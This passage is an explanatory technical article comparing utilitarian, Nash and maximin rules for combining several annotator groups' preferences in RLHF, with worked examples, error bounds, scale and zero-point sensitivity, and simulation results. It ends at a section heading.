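# Nash, utilitarian and maximin aggregation in multi-group preference tuning: what the experiments show

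## Three rules for combining the preferences of several groups

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which a developer adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they choose. This is simplest when annotators agree, but they often don't. Some want short answers and others long ones, some want a refusal where others want help, and political groups can want opposite answers to the same question. A developer could train a separate model for each group, but one who ships a single model to everybody has to decide, openly or by default, how much each group's preferences count.

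The rules that researchers propose most often come from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. The utilitarian rule maximizes the groups' average benefit. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximizes the product of their benefits. The maximin rule maximizes the benefit of the group that fares worst, and a refinement called leximin settles ties. All of these rules need a number for how much each group benefits from a model, which the ordinary tuning procedure provides.

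### The tuning procedure

Preference tuning starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second, longer reply. A preference dataset contains many thousands of these comparisons.

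To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

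The gap is the log-odds that the better answer is chosen. At a gap of 0, the choice is a coin flip. The better answer is chosen 73% of the time at a gap of 1, 88% at 2 and 98% at 4, so each further increase in the gap raises this percentage by less.

The developer then fits a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single score. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Since the formula contains only differences between rewards, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that paired comparisons can identify only relative rewards.

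In the last step the developer tunes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, to earn high reward without moving far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the tuned model can learn to give answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The optimal probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the tuned model close to the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement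 learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims for the same optimum without fitting a separate reward model.

### Group values and the formulas

Suppose now that the annotators fall into $M$ groups and that the developer has kept a label on each comparison recording which group it came from. The developer can then fit one reward function $r_m$ per group and ask how well a given model serves each of them. The value of a model $\pi$ to group $m$ is the average reward that its answers earn under that group's reward function:

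$$V_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_m(x,y)\big].$$

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, call a group a party and allow it to be one person or a body of many annotators, so long as its preferences persist from prompt to prompt. They write the rules as different summaries of the same list of group values, with the developer choosing the model that scores highest:

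$$\text{utilitarian: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} V_m(\pi), \qquad \text{Nash: } \Big(\prod_{m} V_m(\pi)\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{maximin: } \min_m V_m(\pi).$$

The Nash formula is the geometric mean, which ranks models the same way as the plain product. Maximin is also called egalitarian or Rawlsian. In practice, developers still subtract the KL penalty from whichever summary they maximize.

These formulas are points on one scale. Economists call it the isoelastic family and mathematicians know it as the power mean. For positive group values,

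$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} V_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1,\ \alpha \ne 0,$$

with the geometric mean filling the gap at $\alpha = 0$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the average. As $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity, $W_\alpha$ tends to the lowest group value. The lower $\alpha$ is, the more a single badly served group drags down the total. The requirement of positive values has some bite, because comparisons do not fix where zero lies; an experimenter has to choose the zero point and scale of each group's rewards, and that choice can change which model wins.

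It also matters whether the developer applies a rule to each answer or to averages over prompts. Zhong and colleagues average over prompts first and then combine the groups' averages. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) first defines the family of rules for the rewards of a single answer. The order makes no difference for the utilitarian rule, since an average of averages comes out the same either way, but it does for the others. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts give group 1 rewards of 1 and 0 and group 2 rewards of 0 and 1. Both groups average 0.5, because each group's high reward on one prompt offsets its low reward on the other. But each answer gives one group 0, so a maximin rule applied to each answer would prefer a model that gives both groups 0.4 every time.

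*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that seeks the equilibrium of a two-player game between models. Despite the shared "Nash", this is a different idea from Nash aggregation, which maximizes a product of group values.

### Three candidate models

The three rules can select different models even when there are only two groups, weighted equally, and three candidate models. Suppose the lopsided model serves group 1 extremely well and group 2 badly, the even model serves both equally but neither very well, and the mixed model lies between them.

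| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.575** | 0.436 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.550 | **0.529** | 0.40 |
| Even | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.450 | **0.45** |

The utilitarian rule picks the lopsided model, Nash the mixed one and maximin the even one. Moving from the lopsided model to the mixed one lowers group 1's value by a quarter of a point and raises group 2's by a fifth of a point, so the average, which the utilitarian rule maximizes, falls. The Nash rule multiplies the two groups' values, so proportional changes matter. Group 1 keeps 74% of its value and group 2 doubles its own, and the product rises because 0.74 × 2 is greater than 1. Moving from mixed to even leaves group 1 with 64% of its value and raises group 2's by only 12.5%, so the product falls. Maximin still favors the even model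 because group 2 is the worse-off group under the mixed model, and any gain to it outweighs any loss to group 1 that leaves group 1 no lower than group 2.

The example also shows that a label like "Nash" is coarse, because a wide range of $\alpha$ gives the same result. Across the isoelastic family, the lopsided model wins for $\alpha$ from 1 down to about 0.78, the mixed model from there to about −5.5, and the even model below that. Even $\alpha = -3$, a fairly strong aversion to inequality, gives the Nash answer. These boundaries depend on the candidates, so two rules that agree on one set of models may well disagree on another.

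### Weights

Everything so far has counted the two groups equally. Zhong and colleagues do the same and describe equal weighting as a normative choice in its own right. A weighted version needs only a small change. Xiong and Singh write the family as

$$W_{\alpha} = \Big(\sum_m w_m V_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

Their weights apply to objectives such as helpfulness and safety, but they treat groups with one reward function each as a special case of the same problem. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula becomes a weighted product, $\prod_m V_m^{w_m}$.

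If group 1 makes up 80% of the population and the developer weights the groups by size, the weighted geometric means become 0.696 for the lopsided model, 0.626 for the mixed and 0.450 for the even. Nash now picks the lopsided model, which leaves group 2 at 0.20. The switch happens once group 1's weight passes about 69%. The utilitarian choice can also change. With group 1 at 40%, the weighted averages are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.45, so the mixed model wins. Maximin picks the even model at any positive weights, because they drop out of the formula in the limit.

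So a report that a developer "used the Nash rule" is incomplete unless it also says how the groups were weighted. Weighting groups equally gives a community of fifty the same weight as a community of ten thousand. Weighting by headcount gives each person equal weight, which under the Nash rule amounts to multiplying together one factor per person. Weighting by number of comparisons favors those who labeled more. Equal group weights also make the result depend on how the experimenter defines the groups. Splitting one group into two halves with identical preferences increases its influence on the average and the product but leaves the lowest value unchanged.

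### Leximin

Maximin ranks the value pairs (0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.9) equally, although the second is better for one group and no worse for the other. Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each model's group values from lowest to highest and comparing the lowest values, then the second-lowest, and so on until two values differ. Formally, with sorted values $V_{(1)} \le \dots \le V_{(M)}$, leximin ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ when $V_{(k)}(\pi) > V_{(k)}(\pi')$ at the smallest $k$ where the two lists differ.

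If two models give three groups values of (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.6), maximin ranks them equally because the lowest value is 0.4 in both. Leximin then compares the second-lowest values, 0.5 and 0.6, and selects the second model without considering the 0.9. The average (0.60 against 0.53) and the product (0.180 against 0.144) both favor the first model. Leximin's tie-break therefore has real consequences, because it extends maximin's priority for the badly off up the list, one position at a time.

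Leximin is not a member of the isoelastic family, but for any two candidates with different sorted values, a low enough $\alpha$ ranks them as leximin does ($\alpha = -3$ is enough in this example). When group values are averages of continuous scores, exact ties are rare, so leximin and maximin nearly always choose the same model. The refinement is useful when scores are coarse, such as ratings on a short scale, or when no available model can further improve the worst-off group.

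### Why pooling is not the utilitarian rule

The standard alternative to these rules is to discard the group labels and fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Experiments in this field use it as their pooled baseline. This method and the utilitarian rule average different quantities, even though both combine everyone's preferences.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, a paper on maximin tuning, work out what the pooled fit aims at. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the feedback and prefers one answer with probability $p_u$, the pooled reward model tries to match the blended probability $\sum_u \eta_u p_u$. Writing $\Delta_u$ for the reward gap that group $u$ sees between the two answers, the contrast is

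$$\text{pooling: } \sum_u \eta_u\, \sigma(\Delta_u) \qquad\text{against}\qquad \text{utilitarian: } \sum_u \eta_u\, \Delta_u .$$

Pooling averages after the S-shaped curve has squashed the gaps, and the utilitarian rule averages the gaps themselves.

Suppose 60% of annotators favor answer A with log-odds of 2, and 40% favor answer B with log-odds of 4. Members of the larger group choose A about 88% of the time, and members of the smaller group about 2% of the time. In the pooled data A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018, or about 0.54, so the pooled reward model scores A higher. The average reward gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favors B. A stronger preference in the smaller group would not change the pooled result. Even if its log-odds rose from 4 to 40, A would still win 53% of comparisons, because the group already chooses B 98% of the time. If every log-odds were ten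 times smaller, A would win only 49% of pooled comparisons and both procedures would favor B. The logistic curve is close to a straight line near zero, so pooling tracks the average reward when all groups' preferences are mild and can diverge from it when some group feels strongly.

For more than two answers, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of beating the alternatives. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users. Most of them would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs to. The pooled model learns to leave the grant out, although including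 it has the higher average utility. The paper also shows that the pooled ranking matches average utility when, roughly, people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. This condition fails when a group has a strong stake in one particular answer.

Under Borda count, unlike average reward, an answer's score depends on what the annotators happened to compare it with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers, in which raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins. The effect persists even with infinitely many comparisons. In another example, one group strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones and one slightly prefers medium length. Average reward ranks medium last, but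 the pooled fit narrowly ranks it first, because medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either rival under the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper analyzes DPO, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

These are constructed cases, but Shirali and colleagues found a similar split in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and the rest from the distribution of responses. Borda count ranked first a response that no group ranked higher than second, while average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in which responses were compared with each other changed the Borda winner. The estimated rewards depend on an assumption about how people choose survey options, so the example is better evidence that the two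 rules can disagree on real opinions than of how much they disagree.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives worst-case bounds on this gap. It describes the pooled reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" and compares the average utility of the policy tuned on it with the best achievable average. The bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and use a parameter $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient above) to measure how sharply choices follow utility. The shortfall can reach a factor of about $\beta$ with no limit on drift, and can grow exponentially in $\beta$ or without bound when drift is limited. These bounds describe the least favorable populations, and typical ones may do much better.

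Siththaranjan and colleagues show that populations with different average utilities can produce identical unlabeled comparisons, so in general no method can recover average reward from the same pooled data. The utilitarian rule therefore requires information about who chose what, just as Nash and maximin do. Shirali and colleagues still defend average reward as the right target for a single model, partly because reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well can yield different winners under Nash or maximin.

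Reweighting the data does not turn pooling into the utilitarian rule either. Zhong and colleagues distinguish a pooled baseline that counts every comparison equally from one that gives every group the same total weight. Equal group weights correct for some groups labeling more than others, but the second baseline still averages probabilities. They also give an example in which pooling differs from Nash and maximin. Half the population assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to answers A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons are tied on every pair, so pooling may select A or C by chance and leave half the population with a reward of 0. Nash and maximin both select B. The utilitarian rule cannot separate the three answers because they all average ½.

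### Statistical minorities and worst-off groups

Papers on this subject often describe their methods as protecting minorities, but "minority" can mean either a statistical minority, which supplies fewer annotators or comparisons than the other groups, or the worst-off group, which has the lowest value under a given model. Low-income students in the Pell Grant story are both, which is probably why it is persuasive.

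The worst-off group need not be the statistical minority. In the 60/40 example, suppose each group's less-liked answer has reward 0, so that A is worth 2 to the larger group and B is worth 4 to the smaller. A model that always gives B leaves the 60% majority worst off, while a model that always gives A leaves the minority worst off. Which group is worst off therefore depends on the model, whereas which group is the minority depends only on the data.

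Maximin protects only the worst-off group, whatever its size, so a small group that already does well gets no protection from it. Group size matters a lot under pooling. Chakraborty and colleagues, who define the minority by its share of the population, derive a lower bound on the mismatch between the pooled reward model and a group's own. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks. If the small group in an experiment is also the badly served one from the start, the results cannot show whether a rule helped that group because it was small or because it was badly served.

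## What theory predicts and what simulations with known rewards show

The examples so far assumed that the group values were known, but a developer has only labeled comparisons and must estimate each group's reward function from them before applying any rule. Some rules might magnify the estimation errors more than others. Zhong and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in March 2024 and since revised, with simulations added, find that the same error bound covers all three rules. On their analysis, the choice among the rules is therefore normative, not statistical. But the bound holds only for a fixed normalization of the rewards, and changing the normalization can change which model a rule selects.

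### Estimating the groups' rewards

The analysis describes each pair of a prompt and an answer by a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. In practice, these could be the internal representation that a pretrained model computes just before its output layer. Group $m$'s reward is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant:

$$r_m(x,y) = \theta_m^\top \phi(x,y) + C_0.$$

Since $d$ can run to thousands, estimating each group's weights $\theta_m$ separately would take a lot of data. Zhong and colleagues assume that the weights have a shared low-rank structure, $\theta_m = U\alpha_m$, where $U$ is the same for all groups and $\alpha_m$ has only $r$ entries, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. Suppose groups differ only in how much they value brevity, caution and detail. Then $r = 3$, the matrix $U$ describes which features signal each quality, and $\alpha_m$ describes how much group $m$ cares about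 each. Comparisons from all groups help to estimate $U$, but each group has its own $\alpha_m$.

The procedure fits $U$ and all the $\alpha_m$ jointly by maximum likelihood. For each group, it then builds a confidence set of weights that remain plausible given the comparisons. It scores every candidate policy under the least favorable weights in those sets and selects the policy with the highest score. None of the three summaries falls when a group's value rises, so the least favorable weights are those that make each group's value as low as its set allows. A fixed dataset covers some kinds of answers poorly, so a developer who maximizes estimated reward will tend to pick answers whose estimates are too high by luck. Scoring policies pessimistically guards against this.

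### One error bound for three rules

Let $J$ be the chosen summary of the true group values, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the procedure selects. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per group or, if groups differ, the number from the group with the fewest. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The term with $d$ is the cost of learning the shared structure, which the $M$ groups split among them. The $r^2$ term does not shrink as groups join, and the logarithm is the price of being right about all the groups at once. The coefficient $C^*$ measures coverage. It is large when the best policy gives kinds of answers that the comparisons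 rarely tested.

Sharing improves the bound only when there are many groups. The bound for separate estimation has roughly $d$ in place of the first two terms, so, ignoring constants, sharing gives a tighter bound once $M$ exceeds about $r^2 \log d$. With 4,096 features and $r = 3$, that is about 75 groups. For a developer with two or three groups, the theory does not guarantee a gain, although sharing may still help in practice.

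The proof shows why the rules have the same rate. As long as the confidence sets contain the true weights, the pessimistic score $\hat J$ never exceeds the true $J$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic score, $J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*)$, and the loss is at most $J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$, the error in evaluating a single policy. It remains to ask how errors in the group values affect the summary. If $e_m$ is the size of the error in group $m$'s value, the summary's error is at most

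$$\text{utilitarian: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m, \qquad \text{maximin: } \max_m e_m, \qquad \text{Nash: } \frac{V_{\max}}{V_{\min}}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m,$$

where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are limits between which all the group values lie. The estimation theorem bounds every $e_m$ by the same quantity, so each rule inherits the same dependence on $n$, $d$, $r$ and $M$.

However, the constants can differ a lot. The Nash bound contains the ratio $V_{\max}/V_{\min}$, which is fixed in the theorem but grows without limit as some group's value approaches zero. Suppose nine groups have a value of 1 and a tenth has 0.01. A small error in the worst-off group's value changes the average by a tenth of that error and the lowest value by exactly that error, but it changes the geometric mean by about 6.3 times as much. So Nash can be the most error-prone of the three rules when one group fares very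 badly. Coverage can also differ, because $C^*$ refers to the optimal policy under each rule. The guarantee for maximin is weaker if the dataset contains few of the answers that its optimal policy would produce.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$ on every problem. Their proof uses problems in which all groups have identical rewards and comparisons. The three rules coincide in that case, so the lower bound applies to each of them. A gap of about $\sqrt{r}$ remains between the lower and upper bounds.

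All of these results assume that the developer knows which group made each comparison, that preferences don't change, and that annotators answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences to such a system.

### Changing the scale or the zero point

Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so the developer has to choose $C_0$. Zhong and colleagues set it high enough to keep all group values positive, as the geometric mean requires, and note that a different constant may change which policy is chosen.

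Adding a constant to every value can change which model Nash picks. The previous section's three candidate models were lopsided (0.95 and 0.20), mixed (0.70 and 0.40) and even (0.45 and 0.45). If 2 is added to every value, their products become 6.49, 6.48 and 6.00, so Nash switches from the mixed model to the lopsided one. For a large constant $c$, $\log(c + V)$ is close to $\log c + V/c$, so maximizing the product is nearly the same as maximizing the sum, which is the utilitarian rule.

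Such constants do not change the choice made under the utilitarian rule itself, even when each group gets a different one, because they add the same amount to every candidate's average. A constant that all groups share does not change the maximin choice either, but a constant added to only one group's values can. For example, adding 0.3 to group 2's values alone makes the lowest values 0.50, 0.70 and 0.45, which switches the maximin choice from the even model to the mixed one.

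Tripling group 2's values triples all three products, so the Nash choice stays the same. The averages for the lopsided, mixed and even models become 0.775, 0.95 and 0.90, so the utilitarian choice moves from the lopsided model to the mixed one. Their lowest values become 0.60, 0.70 and 0.45, so the maximin choice moves from the even model to the mixed one.

| Change to the rewards | Utilitarian choice | Nash choice | Maximin choice |
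|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant to all groups | Same | Can change | Same |
| Add a constant to one group | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply all groups by one positive factor | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply one group by a positive factor | Can change | Same | Can change |

Within the isoelastic family, only the Nash rule gives the same ranking when each group's scores are rescaled separately, and only the utilitarian rule does when each group's zero point is shifted separately. Researchers often cite the first property in Nash's favor. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that developers need not tune the relative scales of different rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists scale invariance among the properties that only the Nash formula combines, following a 1979 theorem by Mamoru Kaneko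 and Kenjiro Nakamura. The Nash rule still requires a suitable zero point. A reward model's raw scores can be negative, and the product of two negative scores is positive, so a developer has to shift the scores before the Nash formula is meaningful.

Comparisons may not put groups' rewards on a common scale, even though the Bradley-Terry model expresses them all in log-odds. Log-odds measure how consistently a group chooses, which may not match how much the answer matters to its members. If one group's annotators hurry or disagree among themselves, their choices look noisier, the fitted reward gaps shrink and the group loses influence over the average. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) traces the dispute to an old question in welfare economics, whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. The utilitarian rule assumes that it can, while people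 who require invariance to scale and zero point usually do so because they believe it can't.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify utilitarian aggregation. It also shows that when rewards are linear in the features, multiplying the combined reward by a positive constant doesn't change the set of tuned models available across all strengths of the KL penalty. Doubling the combined reward, for instance, has the same effect as halving the penalty. The ratio between the groups' reward scales still matters because it changes which answers the combined reward ranks highest.

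Any experiment that compares the rules thus depends on a normalization. One option is to rescale each group's values so that its worst candidate gets 0 and its best gets 1. The lopsided model then has values of 1 and 0, the mixed model 0.5 and 0.8, and the even model 0 and 1. All three rules choose the mixed model, so an experimenter would report that the choice of rule makes no difference, even though it determines which model is chosen under the original values. Rescaling this way also makes the result depend on the list of candidates, since adding a model that some group hates can change that group's scale.

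### The Nash bargaining variant

John Nash's original problem was a negotiation, in which each side compares a proposed deal with what it would get if talks failed. The Nash bargaining rule subtracts this disagreement value, $d_m$, before multiplying:

$$\max_\pi \prod_m \big(V_m(\pi) - d_m\big)^{1/M} \quad \text{subject to } V_m(\pi) > d_m \text{ for every } m.$$

Adding a constant to group $m$'s rewards shifts $V_m$ and $d_m$ equally, so it cancels in $V_m - d_m$. Changing the scale of those rewards multiplies every candidate's product by the same factor. The rule's choice therefore doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of each group's rewards, as long as the developer transforms the disagreement values along with the rewards.

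A natural choice for those values is what each group gets from the starting model, before preference tuning. Suppose that this is 0.50 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. The even model is then ruled out because it leaves group 1 worse off than before, and the lopsided model beats the mixed one by 0.090 to 0.080. If the starting values are instead 0 and 0.35, the lopsided model is ruled out and the even model beats the mixed one by 0.045 to 0.035. A group that the starting model happens to serve well therefore keeps its advantage. That seems reasonable when two parties bargain over things they own, but it is harder to defend when the starting point reflects whatever text went into a model's training.

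Maximin also has bargaining versions. *Normative Disagreement* lists an egalitarian rule that maximizes the smallest gain over the disagreement value. Its result doesn't depend on the zero point of each party's utility, but still depends on the scale. For two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule removes both dependencies by aiming to give each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

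### How far apart the optimal policies can lie

The three-model example has only a few candidates. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) study the same rules when several agents have different reward functions and the learner can choose any policy, including one that randomizes between actions. They show that Nash is the only measure that satisfies four axioms, apart from transformations of it that preserve its ranking. The measure must be continuous, treat agents alike, prefer any policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and rank two policies using only the ratio of each agent's values under them.

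Maximin fails the requirement about improvements because it ignores gains for anyone but the worst-off; leximin would fix this. Maximin also fails the ratio axiom. In Mandal and Gan's example, one policy gives two agents 0.5 each per step, and another gives them 0.75 and 0.375. Maximin ranks the first policy higher. Multiplying the second agent's rewards by 4 changes the values to 0.5 and 2 under the first policy and 0.75 and 1.5 under the second, and maximin then ranks the second higher. The utilitarian rule switches from the second policy to the first, while Nash ranks the second higher both times. However, the ratio axiom already includes scale invariance, so the theorem gives little reason to choose Nash to anyone who thinks the groups' rewards are already on a common scale.

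Another of their examples shows how much the rules can differ. It has $n$ agents and two actions. Action $a$ gives agent 1 almost nothing ($\delta^n$, where $\delta$ is small) and everyone else 1. Action $b$ gives everyone $\delta$. With ten agents and $\delta = 0.01$, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Rule | Share of action $a$ | Agent 1's value | Value to each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
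| Utilitarian | 100% | About 0 | 1 |
| Nash | About 90% | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Maximin | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maximin gives agent 1 a reward of 0.01, but the other nine agents lose 99% of what they could have had. Nash gives those nine almost everything they could have had and reduces agent 1's reward to 0.001. Which outcome looks unfair depends on whether a reward of 0.01 is trivial or makes the difference between a usable model and a useless one, and the reward numbers alone are not enough to tell.

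Mandal and Gan prove that Nash can't treat anyone much worse than this relative to maximin. If some policy gives every agent a positive value, the Nash policy gives each of the $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of its value under the maximin policy. At the Nash optimum, no other policy $\pi$ can improve the agents' values by a positive percentage on average, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{V_i(\pi)}{V_i(\pi_{\text{Nash}})} \le n.$$

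No term in the sum is negative, so none can exceed $n$, including when $\pi$ is the maximin policy. The guarantee is one half with two groups and one tenth with ten, and the example above comes arbitrarily close to this last limit as $\delta$ shrinks. The argument requires randomized policies, so it does not apply to the deterministic policies that Zhong and colleagues analyze.

The two papers appear to disagree about learning. Mandal and Gan study a learner that does not know how its actions affect later states and improves over many episodes of $H$ steps. Their bound on its accumulated losses grows exponentially with the number of agents under Nash but does not grow with it under maximin, and they prove that the exponential growth under Nash is unavoidable. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the papers scale the Nash objective. Mandal and Gan maximize the product of the agents'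 values, which can be as large as $H^n$, whereas Zhong and colleagues take the $n$th root and keep all values away from zero. When a model gives a single answer to each prompt, $H$ is 1 and the exponential factor disappears from Mandal and Gan's upper bound.

### The simulations

Zhong and colleagues test their procedure on an artificial problem small enough to solve exactly. It has 24 groups, three states (standing for prompts) and nine actions (standing for answers), giving 9³ = 729 deterministic policies. The groups form three clusters of eight with nearly identical preferences within each cluster. Each cluster has a different favorite answer. Of the other six answers, one is a compromise that all clusters like moderately, four are neutral, and one is disliked by everyone. Every comparison pairs the disliked answer with one of the other eight. The true rewards depend on three features,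 and another 21 irrelevant features make estimation harder. In each cluster, half the groups supply $n$ comparisons and the other half supply $2n$. The experiment is repeated 100 times at each value of $n$, which ranges from 150 to 3,000.

The simulation compares the procedure, which targets Nash welfare, with three baselines. One estimates each group's rewards separately. The other two pool all groups into one reward model, weighting either every comparison or every group equally. The Nash-targeted procedure lost less Nash welfare than every baseline at every sample size, and a substantial gap remained for both pooled baselines however much data they used. Using the shared structure reduced the average error in the estimated rewards from 0.622 under separate estimation to 0.399 at $n = 150$, and from 0.225 to 0.119 at $n = 3{,}000$. It did so with only 24 groups and 24 features, even though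 comparing the two bounds without their constants would have favored separate estimation.

The confidence sets were also reliable, if conservative. With a size multiplier of 2.4, they contained the true rewards of all 24 groups in 99.15% of runs, averaged over sample sizes. The paper gives this multiplier as 2.6 in another passage.

Zhong and colleagues then scored the same Nash-targeted policies by their average and lowest group values. On both criteria, the policies lost less than the baseline that pools all comparisons equally, and the groups' losses were more even. But the researchers did not optimize any policy for the utilitarian or maximin rule, so the simulation compares ways of learning from groups and does not directly test how the three rules' outcomes differ.

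The published rewards are simple enough to calculate the missing policies from. The values below are for a typical group in each cluster and include the paper's constant, $C_0 = 8.5$. The last row is the policy that pooling reaches with unlimited data.

| Policy | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 11.83 | 8.08 | 7.92 | **9.278** | 9.115 | 7.92 |
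| Nash optimum | 9.33 | 9.25 | 9.08 | 9.222 | **9.222** | 9.08 |
| Maximin optimum | 9.25 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.194 | 9.194 | **9.17** |
| Pooled | 9.25 | 9.25 | 9.00 | 9.167 | 9.166 | 9.00 |

The utilitarian optimum answers every prompt with cluster 1's favorite, because that cluster's gains slightly outweigh the others' losses. Nash and maximin both give each cluster its favorite on one prompt and differ only in which prompt goes to cluster 1. Pooling produces the compromise answer on every prompt because, across all groups, the compromise beats the disliked answer 84% of the time, while each cluster's favorite beats it only about 74% of the time.

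In this problem, the worst-off cluster does far better under pooling (9.00) than under the utilitarian rule (7.92). If Nash beats the pooled baseline for the worst-off cluster, the margin therefore doesn't measure its advantage over utilitarian tuning, which could be larger, as here, or smaller. The calculation also fits the reported results. With unlimited data, the Nash policy would fall short of the best average and the best lowest value by about half as much as the pooled policy does.

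The Nash optimum here also depends on the constant $C_0$. Any $C_0$ above about 4.75 would have kept the values positive, but if Zhong and colleagues had chosen 100, the Nash optimum would have been the same as the utilitarian one, with cluster 1's favorite on every prompt.

A second simulation uses the groups' choice probabilities directly instead of reward functions, which also allows for cyclic preferences. The method averages the probabilities with equal weight per group and looks for a policy, possibly randomized, that no other policy beats on average. Two groups choose among three answers, and group 2 supplies twice as many comparisons. Weighting every comparison equally leads to group 2's favorite answer, while weighting the groups equally leads to group 1's, which then beats group 2's favorite in about 51% of comparisons. The simulation tests only the effect of weighting, because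 the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules would all choose group 1's favorite if they had to give a single answer. In the rewards that generated the data, that answer is worth 1 to group 1 and 0.2 to group 2, while group 2's favorite is worth 0.1 to group 1 and 1 to group 2.

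## Maximin tuning against a single pooled reward model

Zhong and colleagues ran simulations on artificial answers with known rewards, while Chakraborty and colleagues applied the maximin rule to language models in a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts annotators into groups, fits one reward model per group and then repeatedly updates the language model in favor of whichever group is worst off. In their larger experiment, the maximin model beat a pooled baseline by 10 to 15 percentage points on the minority's win rate. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a named opponent. But this baseline was trained on data in which the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, while the maximin model was trained on balanced data. Against a pooled baseline trained on balanced data, the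 advantage is only 2 to 8 points.

### Sorting annotators and serving the worst-off group

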